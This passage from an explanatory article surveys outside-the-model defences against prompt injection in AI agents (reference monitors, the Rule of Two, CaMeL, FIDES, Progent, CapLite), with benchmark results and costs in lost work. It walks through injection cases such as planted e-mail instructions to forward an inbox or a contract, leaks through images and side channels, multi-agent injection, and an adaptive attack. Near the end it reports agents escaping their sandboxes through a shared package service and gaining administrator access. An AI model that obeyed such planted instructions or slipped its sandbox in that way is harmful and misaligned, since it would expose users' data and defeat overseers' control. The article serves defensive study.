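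The 2021 comparison put the foundation model in the place of the operating system. Here the model is instead an ordinary program, and the software that receives its requests acts as the kernel. Like an infected program, a fooled model can then do damage only within its permissions.

### A checkpoint the model can't talk its way past

A reference monitor is software that allows or refuses each requested action according to a policy, which is a set of written rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

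In the office assistant, the monitor would sit between the model and its tools. If a planted instruction makes the model try to send a contract to a stranger, the monitor blocks the e-mail because the policy allows mail only to colleagues. Least privilege would tighten the policy further. An assistant that only has to answer a question about a delivery date needs to read the supplier's e-mails but doesn't need to send anything. Complete mediation is hard to achieve, as the leaks through images and address look-ups showed.

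Developers often start with a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach but not what it does there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits e-mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions are authorised there. Information-flow control fills this gap. It labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks movements that the labels forbid.

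### The Rule of Two

The simplest approach needs no labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three abilities and advises developers to give an agent at most two of them in one session:

- processing untrustworthy input
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should have a person or another reliable check supervising it. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last item also covers harmful changes that send no data out, such as deleting files.

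Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For an office assistant, only the last option is practical, since the job involves private mail from people the company may not know. An agent can also give up an ability partway through a task. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

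The rule is simple, but developers can easily misapply it. Copilot couldn't send e-mail when Aim Labs attacked it, so its developers could have concluded that it lacked the last ability, even though displaying an image was enough to leak data. Meta also points out that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as false information in an answer.

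### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) lets an agent keep all three abilities by hiding untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. Florian Tramèr, who had co-written the 2021 comparison, was among its designers in 2025. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison for using two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

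Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to find the delivery date in the supplier's latest e-mail and send it to Marta in the warehouse.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program: fetch the latest e-mail from this supplier, extract the delivery date, send the date to Marta.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the e-mail and stores it under a name, as a variable. The planning model never sees the text.
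3. The interpreter gives the e-mail to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for the delivery date.
4. The interpreter tags the answer with its sources and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these two tags as the part that CaMeL adds to the two-model design.
5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the action against the policy. The employee named Marta, so a policy that trusts recipients named by the user lets the message go.

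If the e-mail also contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may follow it, but it can only return text where the program expects a date. The program has no step that forwards a contract, and nothing in the e-mail can add one. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way, by fixing the command before the untrusted text arrives.

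The tags protect against an attack that leaves the program unchanged. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address given in the supplier's e-mail. The program then includes sending the contract, and an attacker who wrote the e-mail chooses the address. The tag shows that the address came from the e-mail, so the interpreter can refuse to send a private document there or ask first.

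An attacker can still make the quarantined model report the wrong date, and CaMeL does not aim to prevent such text-only attacks. Information can also leak through a program's behaviour. If the program opens an outside web page only when a private message mentions a merger, the page's owner can learn of the merger from the visit. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, called side channels, against their own system.

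The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. An instruction they had planted in the database ended up in the summary. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's words, so its planning model read the instruction and added an e-mail to the attacker. All three agents ran CaMeL, though without policies on data.

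The team closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter keep them apart. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the two channels.

### FIDES uses labels

CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, whereas FIDES, developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes and restricts its choices according to what it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all the data is trusted, and only people who may read all the data may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document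 and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules then cover most tools. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The agent may send information only to people whom the labels allow to read it.

With labels alone, reading one stranger's e-mail would make an agent's whole context window untrusted, and the agent would soon be unable to do much. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does. The model can use a variable without seeing its contents, or open it, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

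It can also ask a quarantined model a question whose answer must take a fixed form. Suppose the employee wants the assistant to check three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, so its answer cannot carry a hidden instruction, and the main model continues from there. A second query extracts the date and the participants and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. An attacker could still get an unwanted meeting added to the calendar.

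In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic check had counted three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them and judged that none was a real injection. When FIDES ran without its rules, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough if the model could still choose to open it. The tests left out the fixed-form answers because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed them.

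### Progent checks each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sits between an existing agent and its tools, so it doesn't require a new kind of agent. Its policies are rules about particular tools and inputs, such as "allow Slack messages, but only to Alice". A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

That policy model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker might fool it. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each proposed policy allows anything the old one forbade. If so, the new policy needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect at once.

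Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's to-do e-mail. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that e-mail. The tasks include posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the policy has to be expanded to allow reading mail and posting the summary. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction fools the policy model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

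On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions. In the main test, expansions were all approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about expansions therefore gave no protection, and the result depended on the policy model proposing sensible changes. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

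Such a guarantee still needs testing against attackers who know about it, because a dozen model-level defences had looked far stronger than they were when tested on fixed lists of attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, in the hope that the policy model would allow it.

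Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it 2.6 percent of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under ordinary attack from 45.2 percent to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The adaptive attack probably did worse than the ordinary one because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, which makes it a weak test. The test was also small, with one attack template, one small model and eight user tasks in each of three areas, and it included no attack that used only actions Progent already allowed. In one of the areas, office work, no attacks succeeded even without Progent. Excluding that area, the average attack success rate is about 39 percent without Progent, 6 percent with it, and 4 percent with it under the adaptive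 attack.

### The price in lost work

A monitor that refused everything would block every attack, so a monitor's success at blocking attacks means little without the share of tasks that the agent still completes. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several systems on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of them small. It found that the systems fail in different ways when a weak model has to write part of its own defence. A bad Progent policy can allow an attack, and attacks got through Progent on 14 of the 15 models. A bad CaMeL program usually just fails, and on one model CaMeL had no runnable program in 68 percent of cases.

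Their own system, CapLite, does not rely on the model for this. It uses fixed rules to derive its policy from the tools' descriptions, and it allows a message, payment or other change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object. No attack succeeded in 13,935 trials, although the count excludes attacks that only alter the wording of an answer.

Li and colleagues tested CaMeL and Progent on their open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to change its plan along the way. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, and Progent completed between 3 and 25 percent. CaMeL fixed its program too early, while Progent struggled to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools and blocked the ones it needed. The team had told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the results apply to agents working alone.

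The table shows both security and usefulness, and lists the figure without a defence first. Task figures come from runs without attacks, except in the row for Narisetty and colleagues. The FIDES task figures are simple averages over AgentDojo's four areas.

| Defence | Tested by | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Xu and colleagues | 15 open models | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59% → 25% |
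| Progent | Xu and colleagues | 15 open models | 16.7% → 4.9% | 59% → 44% |
| CapLite | Xu and colleagues | 15 open models | 16.7% → 0% | 59% → 28% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 cases | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45% → 27% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0% | 53% → 0% |
| Progent | Li and colleagues, open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53% → 7% |

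These defences block some tasks by design. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent when the file is untrusted. Other tasks fail because models use the new tools clumsily, and this happens less as models improve. With OpenAI's stronger o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, but used nearly three times as many tokens.

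Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the same trend on a separate set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models can't remove the loss on open-ended work as long as the program has to be complete before the agent reads anything.

### Who writes the policy?

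A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one. Because an agent's task changes with every request, someone has to turn loosely worded instructions into exact rules each time. A colleague can follow "Don't share anything sensitive", but software needs a list of what counts as sensitive and who counts as an outsider.

Even a precise request may not determine which permissions an agent needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two plans for the same task, one that needs access to sensitive local files and one that discloses information to an outside service. Which plan is better depends on the policy. The survey also distinguishes choosing within a permission from widening it. For example, an agent may use a document to find an approved recipient's address, but the document does not authorise the agent to add more recipients.

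Having a model write the policy is convenient, but no one can prove that the policy matches what the user meant. Xu and colleagues' results show that this is a problem in practice. With Progent, attacks succeeded 3.0 percent of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.2 percent of the time against the largest. The larger models followed injected instructions more often, and the policies they wrote didn't make up for it.

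CapLite avoids this by accepting only what the user has stated. If an employee asks it to "pay the supplier what we owe", they have to confirm an amount found in an invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an open research problem.

### Labels that spread to everything

A kernel can follow a file from one program to another, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context window influenced a model's answer. To be safe, the system must assume that all of them did, so the answer inherits the restrictions on everything the model has read. If the assistant reads ten documents with ten different lists of permitted readers, perhaps only the employee is allowed to see the summary. Researchers call this label explosion. Once every piece of data carries every restriction, the labels no longer help to separate safe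 actions from dangerous ones.

Hiding text in variables delays the problem, but the main model still has to read some of that text if its next step depends on it. One proposed remedy is to remove an input, run the model again and see whether it chooses a different action. If it doesn't, that input might not need to pass on its label. This would take extra model calls, and researchers have yet to show that the resulting labels are reliable.

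The labels also have to be right at the start. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the employee's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label could leave the system open to attack.

### People who click yes

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent can all do this, and commercial agents already do it routinely. For example, GitHub's coding assistant in the editor Visual Studio Code reads without asking permission but asks before using other tools.

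Approval works only if people read what they approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant asks an employee for permission 20 times a day over 250 working days, and that one request is malicious. The employee has to notice one bad request among 5,000, most of which look much alike. An attacker can also word the request to look routine.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison with undefended agents is unfair to systems such as FIDES, because tests let the undefended agent take every action without approval, while a careful company would make it ask before each consequential one. FIDES can prove that some actions comply with the policy, so it needs to ask only about the rest.

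The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and tells the model which labels and rules apply, so that the model can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If a trusted colleague's e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can approve the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, these two changes together reduced the number of approval requests by a factor of up to 1.9.

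In the invented example, that would leave the employee to find one bad request among about 2,600. Approving a whole source also makes a careless click more harmful, because it approves any hidden instruction in the e-mail along with the ten jobs. The study counted the approvals agents would have needed and assumed users would grant them, so it doesn't measure how well people judge requests.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

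These controls cost money and leave some work undone, and models have become much harder to fool. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and only 1.5 percent of attacks fooled Claude Fable 5. A company might reasonably wonder why it should accept a less useful assistant to stop attacks that already almost always fail.

However, the attacks in that test were fixed in advance, and even a low success rate gives a persistent attacker a chance of getting through. A correct rule, such as the one against sending contracts to strangers, would remove that chance because it works the same way on every attempt.

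It is up to the company whether an assistant may pay an unfamiliar supplier, and even a model that resisted every attack could guess wrong about it. The case for outside controls is therefore strongest where a single wrong action can do serious damage. The usefulness lost to those controls would be harder to justify for an assistant that only summarises public news.

CaMeL and FIDES, however, don't go as far as treating the model as untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues state that such systems trust the planning model and distrust only the data. If a phrase in the user's request triggered a backdoor in that model, the model could write a harmful program by itself. The policies would still stop some of the program's actions, but separating planning from reading would not help.

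### Will a capable model break out?

A model that is good enough at hacking might attack the monitor instead of obeying it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this objection. OpenAI's agents had been running in separate sandboxes with restricted network connections, but they could all use a shared service that supplied software packages. The service could make requests to the internet on their behalf, and the agents could use it to pass messages between sandboxes. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

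*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that the sandboxes failed because OpenAI had not applied the principles throughout. The package service let requests bypass the network check, carried information between agents that should have been isolated, and had more access than it needed. This diagnosis is fair, but almost any break-in can be explained afterwards as a failure to apply some principle. The diagnosis doesn't show that engineers can apply all the principles in large, general-purpose services, which the paper acknowledges is difficult.

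Controls outside the model are easier to repair without weakening existing protections. If engineers remove a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee. But the monitor is also software and may have flaws, and a model that can find flaws in other programs can look for them there too. Keeping the monitor small gives the model less code to search.
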